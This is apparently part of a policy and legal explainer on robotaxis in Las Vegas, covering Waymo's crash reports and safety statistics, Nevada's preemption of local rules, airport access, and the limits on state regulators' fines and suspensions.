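Waymo's federal reports from Las Vegas include a serious crash two months before the public launch. *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Zeekr Rt) was involved in a crash*, an entry in The Machine Record's public register of robot incidents, includes the text of the crash report. The Zeekr RT is the van that Waymo calls the Ojai.

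According to Waymo, the van was heading south at 9:40 one morning in July 2026 with its automated driving system engaged, and was slowing for a stop sign with its right indicator on. An SUV came up from behind, moved to the right and struck the van's rear right side. The SUV then hit a utility pole, rolled backwards and struck the van again after the van had stopped. The SUV's driver and passenger both went to hospital. The driver had serious injuries, and Waymo didn't know how severe the passenger's were.

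This account comes from Waymo and doesn't explain why the SUV moved right, but if it is accurate, it is hard to blame the van. A simple count would list the crash as one Waymo crash with a serious injury, the same as if the van had run the stop sign.

Nevada's rules may not have required Waymo to report the crash. Waymo had to report it to the DMV if the van was being used for testing, but not if it was already operating under ordinary registration. The Authority's summaries probably won't include the crash, because Waymo had no permit in July. The public knows about it because of the federal order, since anything Waymo told the DMV would be confidential.

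The federal version is also incomplete, with the street names and the day of the month blanked out. The Machine Record gives two report numbers for the crash, so anyone checking the original may need to search for both.

### Waymo's claim of 82 percent fewer injury crashes

Waymo announced in September that its cars nationwide had been in 841 fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have been, a reduction of 82 percent (quoted in Slashdot, *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%*, 2026). The figure covers 271 million driverless miles through June 2026, and Fortune repeated it in November.

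If 841 fewer injury crashes is an 82 percent reduction, human drivers would have had about 1,026 over the same distance, and Waymo had about 185. These totals work out to about 3.8 injury crashes per million miles for the human benchmark and 0.7 for Waymo.

Some headlines described the 841 crashes as 841 injuries, including Loupia's (2026) *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, although the article's summary correctly refers to crashes. The number of injuries avoided could be higher, since one crash can hurt several people. Loupia also noted that the gaps were wider for pedestrians and cyclists, and advised some caution about the method.

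The benchmark is the main reason for caution. Nobody can observe the crashes that human drivers would have had on Waymo's trips, so Waymo has to estimate them. In its earlier safety research, it used police crash records and traffic volumes from the areas where it operates, and added an allowance for injury crashes that never reach the police. Some allowance is fair, because Waymo's cars record their own collisions and many human drivers don't report theirs. But its size affects the result. If a third of the 1,026 expected crashes came from such an allowance, removing it would reduce the benchmark to 684 and Waymo's advantage to 73 percent, which would still be very large.

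An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group that insurers fund, also found that Waymo crashed less often than human drivers. Over roughly 50 million miles, Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The study's 68 percent may differ from Waymo's 82 percent because the study covered less than a fifth of the distance and may have counted different crashes. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, pointed out that crash data for autonomous vehicles is much harder to sort through than data for human drivers, but only a very large error would erase a gap of this size.

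None of Waymo's 271 million miles were in Las Vegas, because the count stops at the end of June 2026 and Waymo's cars began driving there without a specialist in July. The result is good evidence about Waymo's driving system in general, but Las Vegas could differ. Robotaxi crash rates vary between cities, and the advantage over human drivers is widest in Phoenix, according to *Robotaxis in Phoenix have the lowest crash rate among major US cities* (Archer, 2026). Like Las Vegas, Phoenix is a desert city with wide, straight roads, which is encouraging, but it doesn't have the Strip, where large crowds of pedestrians, many of them drinking, are out late at night.

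### What a Las Vegas resident can find out

Residents can download the federal crash data for free from NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*. The monthly files include the company, vehicle model, month, road type, what the car hit and usually a description of what happened. A company may ask NHTSA to keep three items confidential: the version of its driving system, whether the car was within its operational design domain, and the description. The design domain matters because a crash outside it would mean the car was driving somewhere its maker hadn't designed it to drive.

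Two companies may report the same crash, and one company may file several versions of a report, so counting rows in the files overstates the number of crashes. NHTSA supplies an incident number for matching reports of the same crash.

A resident can't find out how far Waymo's cars have driven in Las Vegas. NHTSA doesn't require companies to report their mileage or fleet size, and the trip counts that go to the Authority are confidential. Without the mileage, the public files can't show whether five crashes reflect an alarming rate, such as five in 100,000 miles, or an excellent one, such as five in 10 million.

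With mileage data, even a small fleet would provide useful evidence fairly soon. If Waymo averaged 50 cars in its first six months and each drove 150 miles a day, they would cover nearly 1.4 million miles. They would have about one injury crash at Waymo's national rate and about five at the human benchmark rate. Zero or one would be fairly strong evidence that the cars were safer than the benchmark, because a fleet crashing at the benchmark rate would have so few only about 4 percent of the time. It would take much longer to tell whether Waymo was doing better or worse in Las Vegas than in its other cities.

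Waymo could publish its Las Vegas mileage voluntarily. The Authority could also ask for it as a condition of a permit, although Waymo might claim that the number is proprietary.

Anyone who sees a robotaxi do something dangerous can report it to NHTSA, even if there was no crash. A complaint to the Authority may also be useful, because NRS 706B.220 ties the Authority's access to company records to the investigation of complaints. If an Ojai blocked an ambulance in Spring Valley and a neighbour complained, the Authority could ask Waymo for its record of the incident. It would have to keep the record itself confidential, even from the neighbour.

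## What the county, the cities and the airport may require

Clark County and its cities can't require Waymo to get a local robotaxi permit, charge it a fee for each car or write driving rules only for driverless vehicles. Waymo must still follow local rules that bind every motorist, and it may need the same business licences as other companies. The main exception is Harry Reid International Airport, which the county owns. The county can turn a robotaxi company away from the airport, charge it and set the terms for operating there.

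### Two overlapping bans

Nevada preempts local rules on driverless cars, meaning that state law bars local governments from making them. In 2017, Assembly Bill 69 put one ban in chapter 482A and another in chapter 706B.

The first is in NRS 482A.110, in the Nevada Revised Statutes chapter on the vehicles themselves. Only the Nevada DMV may regulate the technology of autonomous vehicles, and any local ordinance on it is void. Subsection 2 also forbids local governments from imposing "any tax or fee" or "any other requirement" on an autonomous vehicle or a person who operates one. This protection doesn't depend on a network company permit, so Waymo already had it in July, when its driverless cars carried only employees.

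The second ban, in NRS 706B.290, covers network companies. Under this section of the Nevada Revised Statutes, a local government may not:

- tax a company that is operating within its permit, or charge a fee on the company or its cars;
- require such a company to get a local certificate, licence or permit for its service;
- impose any other requirement on a network company that doesn't apply to everyone who operates a motor vehicle in the area.

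Under the section, local governments may still require ordinary business licences, and airports may set their own conditions. Robotaxis also remain subject to three taxes. Two are county surcharges on the tax that owners pay when they register a vehicle, so a county can still collect some money from a robotaxi fleet.

The two bans are inconsistent, because the exceptions in NRS 706B.290 limit only "this section" and NRS 482A.110(2) has none. Read literally, NRS 482A.110(2) would stop the county from charging Waymo at the airport, or even from applying a parking rule to an Ojai. The legislature can't have meant that, because the same act would then preserve airport fees in one chapter and abolish them in another. A court would probably give the specific exceptions priority and read "any other requirement" as a requirement aimed at autonomous vehicles. Still, a company could use the literal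 wording to challenge an airport fee.

The overlap helps a company that exceeds its permit. If Waymo put 1,001 cars into service in its first year, one more than its permit allows, the county could argue that Waymo was operating outside its permit and had therefore lost the first two protections in NRS 706B.290. But a county fee on the cars would still violate NRS 482A.110(2).

### The Strip and local business licences

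Most of the Strip lies in unincorporated Clark County, where the county commission, not the Las Vegas city council, is the local government. The city's rules matter for trips downtown, and Henderson's would matter if Waymo expanded there.

Waymo needs a state business licence, since chapter 706B exempts nobody from that requirement. The county and each city where Waymo does business may also require their own licences, as long as they treat Waymo like other businesses. The launch announcements don't name any local licences, so it is unclear which ones Waymo holds. Gioino (2026) reported in *Tesla asked Las Vegas for 5,000 robotaxi permits* that a county spokesperson listed Business License, the fire department and the airport among the departments that robotaxis affect.

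Tesla is spending $3.1 million to convert a 37,000-square-foot building in the southwest of the valley into a robotaxi depot, according to Gioino. The ban on requirements that don't apply to "all persons who operate a motor vehicle" is most sensibly read as leaving the county's fire code in force there, because the code applies to Tesla as the occupier of a building, whatever business it runs. Read literally, the ban would exempt the depot from the code, because most motorists don't occupy a depot.

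### The county's 2015 dispute with Uber and Lyft

Clark County tested a similar state law soon after Uber and Lyft arrived. In November 2015 the commissioners approved a $25 fee for ride-hailing drivers. The fee covered the unincorporated county and applied to drivers who also worked with other companies as independent contractors, according to Insurance Journal's *County in Nevada Approves $25 Fee for Rideshare Drivers* (2015). The ordinance also required ride-hailing companies to submit a monthly list of their drivers.

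KNPR's *Clark County To Reconsider Ride-Hailing Ordinance* (2015) reported that the district attorney had concluded the list violated state law. Route Fifty's *Is This County's Regulation of Uber Legal?* (2015) quoted the opinion, under which the county could add a rule for ride-hailing only if the rule was "generally applicable to any other business" in its area. Taxi companies didn't have to supply such lists or pay the same fees. Uber accused the commissioners of protecting the taxi industry from competition.

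In early December, the commissioners dropped the requirement for driver lists and passed the licensing ordinance. Under the same legal opinion, the airport could still demand the lists, and the commissioners urged the Department of Aviation to do so, according to KNPR's *County Backs Off Requiring Driver Lists For Ride-Hailing Companies* (2015). Lyft had already agreed to provide a list on request under a temporary airport permit. Uber had not accepted the airport's terms, and drivers had received 1,575 citations since August for picking up or dropping off there without a permit, Insurance Journal (2015) reported.

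Robotaxi companies have even stronger protection from local rules on ordinary streets. Their business licences must meet much the same test as in 2015, but any other local rule must apply to all motorists. An ordinance that treated taxis, Uber drivers and robotaxis the same would not bind Waymo if it left out people driving their own cars to work.

### Access to Harry Reid International Airport

NRS 706B.290 lets an airport require a network company to get a permit, pay a fee and comply with "any other requirement to operate at the airport". Unlike the rules for the streets, these conditions don't have to apply to everyone, so the Department of Aviation could admit one robotaxi company and refuse another, at least under this section.

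The Nevada Transportation Authority's August approvals included Harry Reid airport in the companies' operating area but barred them from serving it without the department's authorisation. In the application that the Authority published in June, Waymo had also asked to serve Henderson Executive Airport, a smaller county airport south of the Strip. The statute's airport exception is not limited to Harry Reid, so the county can set conditions at Henderson Executive too.

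Where an airport trip begins is less clear, because a traveller could walk to a nearby hotel and order a car from there. Tesla's interim permit addressed this by banning pickups within a quarter of a mile of the airport unless the airport operator authorised them. The Authority set that buffer, as it can restrict where a company operates. The county's power covers operating "at the airport", so it probably couldn't create a buffer on surrounding streets by itself.

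Zoox was the first robotaxi company to serve the airport, starting on 3 September. The Authority had amended its permit in July to allow fares, and NHTSA had granted its federal exemption on 31 July. Zoox was then the only autonomous-vehicle company with the county's authorisation, according to AviationPros' *Zoox Launches First Fully Driverless Robotaxi Service at Las Vegas Airport*. In FOX Business' *Zoox launches robotaxi service at Las Vegas airport*, Zoox's policy director, Ron Thaniel, thanked both the Department of Aviation and the state. In Electronics360's *Zoox robotaxi deployment begins in Las Vegas* (2026), the county's aviation director, James Chrisley, described the airport's modernisation as a chance to help shape how new technology fits into a complex airport.

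Waymo followed on 21 October, 37 days after its public launch, opening airport trips to its current Las Vegas riders. It planned to add more riders gradually before making the trips available to everyone. Waymo and KTNV's *Zoox robotaxis now picking up and dropping off travelers* describe the two services' arrangements.

| | Zoox | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Airport service began | 3 September 2026 | 21 October 2026 |
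| Pickup | Level 0 at Terminals 1 and 3 | Ground-level autonomous-vehicle zones at Terminals 1 and 3 |
| Drop-off at Terminal 1 | Next to the departures check-in area | Ground-level autonomous-vehicle zone |
| Drop-off at Terminal 3 | Level 0 | Ground-level autonomous-vehicle zone |
| Where riders can go | Several Strip resorts, the convention center and the Sphere | Anywhere in Waymo's 24-square-mile service area |

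A passenger flying from Terminal 1 therefore has a shorter walk to check-in from a Zoox than from a Waymo, unless Waymo has moved its drop-off point since October.

Waymo's announcement doesn't give the airport's fee or the length of the agreement. Zoox said its riders might pay extra for airport trips, according to KTNV's *Zoox to begin charging for robotaxi rides in Las Vegas*. Zoox might also add charges at the Sphere and T-Mobile Arena, so its airport surcharge might not match what the county collects.

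If Waymo uses the airport's general permit for ground transport, the county could end its airport service within about a month without having to prove that Waymo had broken a rule. Waymo may have a separate agreement. County commissioners approved a version of the general permit that took effect in January 2023 and runs from month to month until the end of 2027 at the latest. Either side can end it on 30 days' written notice, according to Harry Reid International Airport's *AVI Permit Application*. "AVI" stands for "Automated Vehicle Identification", a system for identifying vehicles at the airport that is unrelated to automated driving.

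The county could also require information as a condition of airport access. For example, it could require Waymo to report every crash at the terminals within a day, even though the Authority receives only summaries. A demand for crash reports from the whole valley would be harder to justify as a requirement "to operate at the airport".

### A county fee on each robotaxi

Both state bans forbid the commissioners from charging a fee on robotaxis, however small. An annual fee of $25 per car, the same amount as the 2015 fee on drivers, would cost Waymo only $25,000 a year for a full fleet of 1,000 cars.

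Calling the charge a business licence fee wouldn't help if only robotaxi companies had to pay it. The county would have a better case if it charged every business, including plumbers and florists, $25 per vehicle. That would be a general licence fee, and Waymo would pay more only because it had more cars. Extending the fee just to taxis and ride-hailing companies probably wouldn't be enough, because most businesses still wouldn't pay it.

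### A ban on stopping on the Strip

If the county banned all vehicles from stopping on a stretch of the Strip between 6 p.m. and 2 a.m., Waymo would have to comply because the ban would apply to everyone who operates a motor vehicle there. The ban would affect robotaxis more than commuters, but the test in NRS 706B.290 depends only on whom a rule applies to.

An exemption for taxis would make the ban easier to challenge, because Waymo could argue that the ban is not a rule "of general applicability to all persons who operate a motor vehicle". The county might reply that general traffic rules often have exceptions, such as those for ambulances. That reply is weaker for taxis because, unlike ambulances, they compete with Waymo for passengers.

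The county also couldn't use a traffic rule to regulate the driving system. An ordinance requiring vehicles on the Strip to recognise a particular hand signal, even if it applied to every vehicle, would be a technology requirement for an Ojai, and only the DMV may impose those.

The county can write a valid rule but may still lack some means of enforcing it. For example, it already has an ordinance on mobile billboards on the Strip, but wants the legislature to let police tow the ones that violate it (Lyle, 2026, *Clark County wants utility fee transparency, crack down on illegal mobile billboards*).

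### A resort's pickup zone

State preemption restricts governments, so a resort can still admit robotaxis to its driveway, exclude them or charge them for using its land. It could also favour one company. Waymo has a partnership with The Venetian Resort. When Motional's Uber rides began in March, its cars used the existing rideshare zones at Resorts World and Encore, along with curbside stops downtown (Motional, 2026).

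A resort's refusal to admit Waymos could also lead the company to violate NRS 706B.270, which forbids taking passengers to a destination other than the one they directed. If the Luxor doesn't admit Waymos, for example, a car taking a passenger there may have to stop on a nearby street. Waymo can avoid the problem by showing the alternative drop-off point in the app before the trip and letting the passenger accept it.

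The case changes if the county requires the refusal. Suppose it approved a new casino only if the casino banned robotaxis. The condition would formally bind the casino and not Waymo, but its whole purpose would be to restrict robotaxis, and a court would probably see it as a way around the state bans. But requiring the casino to build a pickup area big enough for all its visitors' cars would be ordinary land-use planning.

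### Waymo's agreement with Allegiant Stadium

Waymo's agreement with the Raiders and the stadium works much like a resort's pickup zone. Waymo says the agreement covers concerts and other major events as well as football games. It doesn't replace the Authority's permit or entitle Waymo's cars to pass a police roadblock outside the stadium.

The stadium is a less simple case because a public body, the Las Vegas Stadium Authority, owns it, and a company connected to the Raiders runs it. If the Authority charged Waymo for the pickup area, Waymo could argue that a local government was charging it a forbidden fee. NRS 706B.290 has an exception for airports but none for stadiums.

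That argument should fail if Waymo agreed to the payment in a contract. The statute forbids local governments to "impose" fees, and a payment for using a particular piece of land is closer to rent. The argument would be stronger if the owner charged every robotaxi that stopped on a public road near the stadium, because the robotaxi companies would have no contract to accept or decline.

The agreement makes Waymo the stadium's "Official Autonomous Ride-Hailing Partner". Waymo dropped the word "Autonomous" in its October announcement, which made the partnership sound broader. Neither title bars other robotaxis from dropping off passengers there.

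### Statewide rules or local control

Kristopher Sanchez, whose state department includes the Authority, defended Nevada's framework as a clear process for innovation that also maintains oversight. A single set of rules is practical in Las Vegas because a trip from Spring Valley to downtown passes from the county's jurisdiction to the city's within a few miles, and separate permits could leave a passenger unable to complete it. Statewide rules also make it harder for local officials to protect established businesses, as Uber complained they were doing in 2015.

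The convenience argument is weaker for rules about where cars may stop. A robotaxi company can program its cars with different rules for different streets, which most human drivers would have more trouble remembering. The county also knows more than a state agency about local traffic, events and emergency routes.

Clark County mainly objects to having to deal with the consequences of decisions it doesn't make. A fire crew may have to move a stalled robotaxi, but the annual assessment that Waymo will pay the Authority can be spent only on regulating network companies, not on reimbursing the fire department. Still, the county doesn't seem to be trying to keep robotaxis out. It told Gioino that it was still working out "how best to facilitate these types of operations".

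The taxi and limousine operators complained to the Authority about crowded roads and too many cars. The county could do little for them under current law, since it can't limit the number of robotaxis either.

The county's strongest case is for getting information and money for emergency services. The legislature could provide both without letting each city issue permits. For example, it could require companies to report blocked roads to the county within a day and direct part of the state assessment to local fire departments. But the four bills that county officials outlined in early August for the 2027 session concerned tenants' utility charges, death certificates, mobile billboards and the public administrator's office, not robotaxis.

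## Fines, suspensions and the limits on Nevada's regulators

Neither of Nevada's two regulators has a clear power to take a robotaxi fleet off the road if a software fault makes it drive dangerously. The Nevada DMV regulates the technology but can fine a company only $2,500 per violation. The Nevada Transportation Authority can impose fines of $100,000 or revoke a permit, but only for wilful violations that create a danger unrelated to chapter 482A, the chapter on the vehicles. A rule also lets the Authority suspend any permit for 60 days, though it may go further than the statute allows.

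### Who may regulate what

NRS 482A.110, in the Nevada Revised Statutes, allows only the DMV to "impose any requirement relating to the technology" of an autonomous vehicle. A technology requirement from any other governmental body, including the county and the Authority, is void.

The DMV can do little with this monopoly. Under NRS 482A.100, its regulations may not add to the chapter's requirements for testing or operation, and they take effect no sooner than 180 days after the DMV adopts them. If a series of crashes convinced the DMV that driverless cars needed a second braking system, it couldn't require one unless cars without it couldn't reach a minimal risk condition. Otherwise, the legislature would have to add the requirement.

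Two provisions prevent the Authority from regulating autonomous-vehicle technology. NRS 706B.080 bars the Authority from adopting regulations on any matter described in chapter 482A, which includes human operators, registration and operational design domains as well as technology, but it applies only to regulations. The prohibition in NRS 482A.110 covers every kind of requirement, including a condition in one company's permit, but only if the requirement relates to technology.

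A regulation confining all robotaxis to dry weather would therefore violate both provisions. If the Authority put the same limit in Waymo's permit, Waymo would have to show that it concerned the technology. Waymo probably could, because the main reason to keep a driverless car out of the rain is doubt about its sensors.

The Nevada Transportation Authority accepts that regulating self-driving technology is the DMV's job. Partly for this reason, it rejected a protest by taxi companies against Uber's subsidiary Aviari on 14 August 2026. The taxi companies had cited safety problems at Waymo and Tesla, and the Authority replied that chapter 706B gave it no basis for judging the safety of another operator's driving system. That is a fair reading of the law, but it left the taxi companies with nowhere useful to raise their concerns, because the DMV doesn't test the cars.

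### The penalties

| | Nevada DMV | The Authority |
|---|---|---|
| Largest fine | $2,500 for a violation | $100,000 per violation |
| What it can punish | Any violation of chapter 482A or the DMV's rules | A wilful violation that endangers public safety "in a manner unrelated to" chapter 482A |
| Suspension or revocation | Not in the chapter's penalty section | Yes, on the same conditions as a fine |
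| Criminal penalty | A gross misdemeanour for knowingly falsifying a document | None |

Chapter 482A has no rule for counting violations. If a faulty update made 50 Ojais unlawful to operate, the DMV might count one violation or 50, and the maximum fine would be $2,500 or $125,000. The higher figure fits the chapter better because its requirements apply to each vehicle. Any power to suspend a car's registration would have to come from the DMV's regulations or the general law on registration.

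The Authority's conditions are in section 706B.280 of the Nevada Revised Statutes. A violation must be wilful, which excludes honest mistakes, and it must create danger, which excludes most paperwork offences. It must also create that danger "in a manner unrelated to" chapter 482A, which excludes a good deal more. That chapter covers a car's ability to obey traffic law and to stop safely after a failure, so almost any danger from the way a robotaxi drives is related to it.

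Most of the remaining cases involve decisions by the company's staff. If Waymo knowingly left its emergency line for first responders unanswered to save money, the Authority could fine it or revoke its permit. In setting the fine, the Authority would have to consider Waymo's size, its record, the severity of the violation and any good-faith effort to fix the problem.

The legislature must have meant these conditions to apply to the section's last option too, which allows "any combination" of fines and suspensions but doesn't repeat the conditions. If they didn't apply, as a lawyer for the Authority might argue, the Authority could impose a fine and a suspension together for a trivial violation but would need to prove wilfulness and danger to impose either one alone.

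### The 60-day suspension

The Authority's own rules are broader. Under Nevada Administrative Code (NAC) 706B.315, it may suspend any permit for up to 60 days "at any time, for good cause shown". Good cause means any condition or event that endangers or may endanger public safety. The danger can come from the driving system, and the company need not have broken a rule. The section requires notice and a hearing for other suspensions, but apparently not for these.

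If Waymo's cars started running red lights on the Strip one Friday night, the Authority would naturally want to use this rule.

Waymo could answer that the legislature has already decided when the Authority may suspend a permit, and that a regulation can't remove the legislature's conditions. It could add that suspending a permit for running red lights would regulate a matter described in chapter 482A, which the Authority's regulations may not do.

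The Authority could reply that NRS 706B.280 concerns punishment for violations, while a 60-day suspension protects the public from a danger that may not involve a violation. The legislature told the Authority to adopt the regulations needed to carry out the chapter, and an agency that licenses passenger services arguably needs a way to stop them in an emergency. Nevada's general law on administrative procedure also lets agencies suspend a licence immediately when public safety requires it, but they must decide the case within 45 days unless the licence holder agrees to a longer period.

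I think Waymo has the better argument about the red lights. NRS 706B.280 describes suspension as one of the "penalties", so it is hard to treat it as anything else. It would also be odd if the Authority could suspend a company for accidentally endangering people through its software but not for doing so wilfully. The rule is easier to defend for dangers outside chapter 482A, such as the unanswered emergency line.

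A court might never have to decide this, because few companies would want to sue to keep operating cars that run red lights, and Waymo has voluntarily paused parts of its service before.

Another part of NAC 706B.315 has a similar problem. It lets the Authority suspend or revoke a permit, after a hearing, for failing to comply with any provision of chapter 706B. Read literally, that includes filing an annual report a day late. The statute wouldn't allow a suspension for that, because a late report doesn't endanger anyone.

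### Tesla's ten-car permit

Tesla's interim permit of 27 July 2026 shows how tightly the Authority may try to restrict a company through permit conditions. Tesla had applied to use 5,000 cars, and the permit allowed ten. Popa (2026) called the gap stark in *Tesla asked Nevada for 5,000 Vegas robotaxis and got 10*.

On 12 June, Tesla asked for temporary authority to begin limited operations while its main application was pending. Commissioner Louis Csoka granted this in an order dated 25 June, and the permit followed about a month later. The Authority had not yet voted on the other 4,990 cars. It approved all 5,000 on 20 August, the day after Popa's article appeared. *Tesla gets Nevada approval for up to 5,000 Robotaxis* (Alvarez, 2026) reported that this approval replaced the interim order.

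The temporary authority came with these conditions, among others:

| Condition | What it seems to regulate |
|---|---|
| No more than ten cars | The size of the business |
| Trips only in the Strip corridor, within an approved area | Where Tesla offers rides |
| No passengers on roads with speed limits above 45 mph | Where Tesla offers rides, or the speeds its system can handle |
| "Appropriate human supervision" under SAE standards | The driving system, or the staff who watch it |
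| Reports within five working days of crashes, security incidents, data interruptions and disabled cars | Information |

The argument that some of these conditions regulate technology is fairly strong. Chapter 482A defines an operational design domain partly by types of road and ranges of speed, so a limit on fast roads restricts the domain in which Tesla's system may carry passengers. The obvious reason for such a limit is doubt about how well the system drives at higher speeds. Less than three weeks later, the Authority said that technology was the DMV's responsibility.

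The Authority could reply that it was defining the scope of a permit. The speed condition limited only paid passenger service and didn't affect Tesla's general right to operate the car, so it didn't stop Tesla from sending an empty car along a faster road. Several provisions of chapter 706B refer to the scope of a permit, which would make little sense if every permit had to allow everything.

This reply works well for the ten cars and the Strip corridor. The speed limit is a closer case, but I lean towards the Authority because the condition depends on the road's posted limit, not the car's speed. The June order was worded worse, barring passenger trips on "any Nevada highway" as well as on roadways with limits above 45 mph. Chapter 482A defines a highway as practically any public road, so a very literal reader could have concluded that Tesla couldn't carry passengers anywhere. The July permit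 dropped the phrase "any Nevada highway".

The supervision condition is the hardest to defend, because the Authority can't take away a qualifying car's right to drive empty by calling its condition a matter of scope. But if Tesla's cars were level 4, as chapter 706B requires, they didn't need a person to take over, so the condition's "appropriate" supervision under the SAE standard could mean no supervision at all.

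The press understood the condition differently. Popa, citing Fortune, described it as a step back from how Tesla operates elsewhere. The Authority probably wanted somebody to watch the cars, but it also required Tesla to tell passengers before each trip that the car was driverless. Passengers would have been confused if they then found a supervisor in the front seat.

The duty to report within five days is easier to justify because it requires Tesla to provide information, not to change how it builds or runs its system. But it is very broad. The June order covered any incident that left a car inoperable "for any length of time", so Tesla would have had to report a car that stalled at a green light for ten seconds.

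Tesla had little reason to challenge any of this. Without the interim order, the company couldn't have charged anyone until regulators approved its full application. Chapter 706B doesn't mention temporary permits, so a court that struck down the supervision condition might have struck down the whole order.

It is harder to say how far the Authority may limit the scope of a full permit. If it could set any limits it liked, the rule that it "shall issue" a permit to a qualified applicant would mean little, because it could confine Waymo to a single block of the Strip. A sensible approach would be to accept limits that the applicant proposed or that chapter 706B supports, and to be suspicious of limits that reflect the Authority's own doubts about the driving system.

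### Impounding a car that leaves its permitted area

NRS 706B.070 exempts a network company from chapter 706, the law on taxis, limousines and other carriers, only to the extent that its services fall within its permit. A company that exceeds the permit's limits on scope may lose that protection.

The Authority has stronger tools under chapter 706. Its agenda for 20 August listed 30 enforcement items, and 12 involved an impounded vehicle. If Tesla had carried a passenger along Interstate 15 under its interim permit, the Authority could have argued that the trip fell outside the permit, that chapter 706 therefore applied, and that it could impound the car. It wouldn't have had to prove that Tesla acted wilfully or endangered anyone.

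Tesla's best reply would be that this makes the conditions in NRS 706B.280 pointless, since the Authority could describe any violation as operating outside the permit. That reply is persuasive for a late report or a missing decal, but much less so when a company carries passengers somewhere it had no permission to serve.

### Changes to Waymo's operating area

Waymo's full permit raises the same issue to a lesser degree. The Nevada Transportation Authority announced in August that companies would need its approval before changing their operational design domain, geofence or "operating parameters".

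Requiring the Authority's approval for a new geofence seems lawful. If Waymo wanted to add Henderson to its service area, the Authority would be deciding where a permitted business may sell rides.

A change to the design domain, however, could require the Authority to rule on the technology itself, which chapter 482A places outside its power. Suppose Waymo improved its software so that the Ojai could handle heavier rain. The DMV doesn't appear to require a new certificate for new software, so the only state approval Waymo needed would be the Authority's. If the Authority refused because it doubted the software, Waymo would have a good case that the refusal was void.

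The legal basis for the approval requirement is also unclear. Tesla's interim permit cited NRS 482A.100, but that section gives powers to the DMV and doesn't mention the Authority. The draft of Waymo's order in the August meeting papers allowed service "within the Operational Design Domain" and had no clause about changing that domain. The commissioners may have added one at the meeting, as they seem to have done with the emergency contact.

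Without such a clause, Waymo could argue that its permitted domain grows whenever its system improves. The Authority would say that the domain is the one described in the application. That reading is more natural, because under Waymo's reading the company could widen its own permit with a software update.

The rule shouldn't apply when a company becomes more cautious. "Changes" literally includes reductions, but if Waymo found that the Ojai drove badly in dust storms, it would want to stop service in them at once. The sensible reading is that a company may always do less than its permit allows.

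### Who gets the traffic ticket

Police officers are often the first officials to deal with a badly driven robotaxi, and they don't need to know which agency regulates what. Since Waymo can be the driver under traffic law, the ticket should go to Waymo, not the passenger or the technician who switched on the system.

An officer who stops an empty Waymo Ojai has nobody to give a ticket to. Waymo must keep a registered agent in Nevada to receive legal papers, so the police know where to send it.

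Who would be ticketed on an Uber trip in a Motional car is less clear. Uber's app sends the booking, and Motional's system drives the car. Motional seems more likely to be ticketed, because accepting a booking sets a destination but doesn't by itself engage the driving system. If Uber's dispatch software started the car automatically, Motional could argue that Uber had caused the system to engage.

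Traffic tickets are a weak way to control a fleet. Licence points may make a person drive more carefully, but Waymo has no driving licence, and an ordinary fine is trivial for a company that can pay for hundreds of cars.

### A construction zone, a fire engine and an overcharge

| Event | Who gets a ticket | What the DMV could do | What the Authority could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| An Ojai drives into a closed construction zone | Waymo | Fine Waymo up to $2,500 if the car violated chapter 482A | Probably not fine Waymo; perhaps suspend its permit for 60 days |
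| An Ojai blocks a fire engine | Waymo | The same | Fine Waymo up to $100,000 or revoke its permit, if Waymo acted wilfully and the danger didn't come from the technology |
| Waymo charges more than its filed fare | Nobody | Nothing | Handle a complaint, but probably not impose a fine |

The construction zone example is realistic because Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 robotaxis in June 2026 after some drove into closed highway work zones, according to a news report that the taxi companies cited in their petitions to the Authority.

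If an Ojai did this in Las Vegas, the police could stop it and cite Waymo the same day. The DMV would have a harder task, because one mistake doesn't prove that a car is incapable of obeying traffic law, and it is uncertain whether chapter 482A requires an empty car to have that ability. A software fault that sent many cars into work zones would be better evidence. The Authority couldn't fine Waymo even if it had known about the fault and kept the cars running, because the danger would still come from the driving system. NHTSA could order a recall, so the federal government has the clearest power over the fault.

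In the fire engine case, the Authority's powers depend on why the car didn't move. If the software failed to recognise the engine, the danger relates to chapter 482A, and the Authority has no more power than it did with the construction zone. If firefighters called Waymo's emergency contact and nobody answered because the company had knowingly left the night shift unstaffed, the Authority could use its full penalties, though the firefighters might still have to push the car out of the way.

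A formal complaint from the fire department would move slowly:

1. The Authority's staff have 20 days to send Waymo a copy.
2. Waymo has 15 days after receiving it to respond, and staff can extend this for good cause. If Waymo doesn't answer without a good excuse, the Authority treats the facts in the complaint as admitted.
3. Staff investigate and recommend a solution. The rules on complaints give them no deadline.
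4. If that fails and the Authority finds probable cause, it must schedule a public hearing and order "appropriate interim relief".
5. The Authority must give at least ten days' notice of the hearing.

Waymo could therefore answer 35 days after the complaint, before staff had finished investigating. The 60-day suspension is the only power the Authority can clearly use quickly, which is another reason its doubtful legal basis matters.

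Suppose Waymo deliberately charges $40 for a ride that should cost $15 under its filed rates. The Authority clearly has power over fares, and the overcharge has nothing to do with technology. But overcharging a passenger doesn't normally endanger public safety, so NRS 706B.280 allows neither a fine nor a suspension, however many passengers Waymo overcharges.

The Authority seems to assume otherwise in its rules. NAC 706B.475 provides for disciplining a company that gives an unlawful rebate or uses a false receipt to evade the chapter. The rule relies on the powers in NRS 706B.280, however, and a false receipt endangers the public no more than an inflated fare does.

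The passenger could complain, and staff could recommend a refund. The passenger could also sue for the $25 difference, but few people would sue over that amount. A company that systematically overcharged would face more risk from a class action, or from the attorney general under consumer-protection law, than from the agency that approved its permit.

### Proposals to change these powers

A 2025 Nevada bill to require a human operator in fully autonomous vehicles failed. Its main proposal concerned the cars, so it wouldn't have settled who can stop a dangerous fleet.

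Kristopher Sanchez, whose department includes the Authority, said in August that he supported the Authority's commitment to "make adjustments when appropriate" for the safety of passengers. The Authority could make some changes to its rules itself, such as shortening the deadlines for complaints or specifying which changes to an operating area need approval. It can't remove the conditions in NRS 706B.280 or give itself power over technology, because both limits are in statute.

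When the legislature meets in 2027, it could close most of the gap with two amendments. One would let the DMV suspend a vehicle's certification when evidence shows that its driving system is dangerous. This would fit the current division of work better than giving technical decisions to the Authority, although the DMV would need staff who could judge the evidence. The other would let the Authority fine companies for wilful violations that cheat passengers without endangering them.

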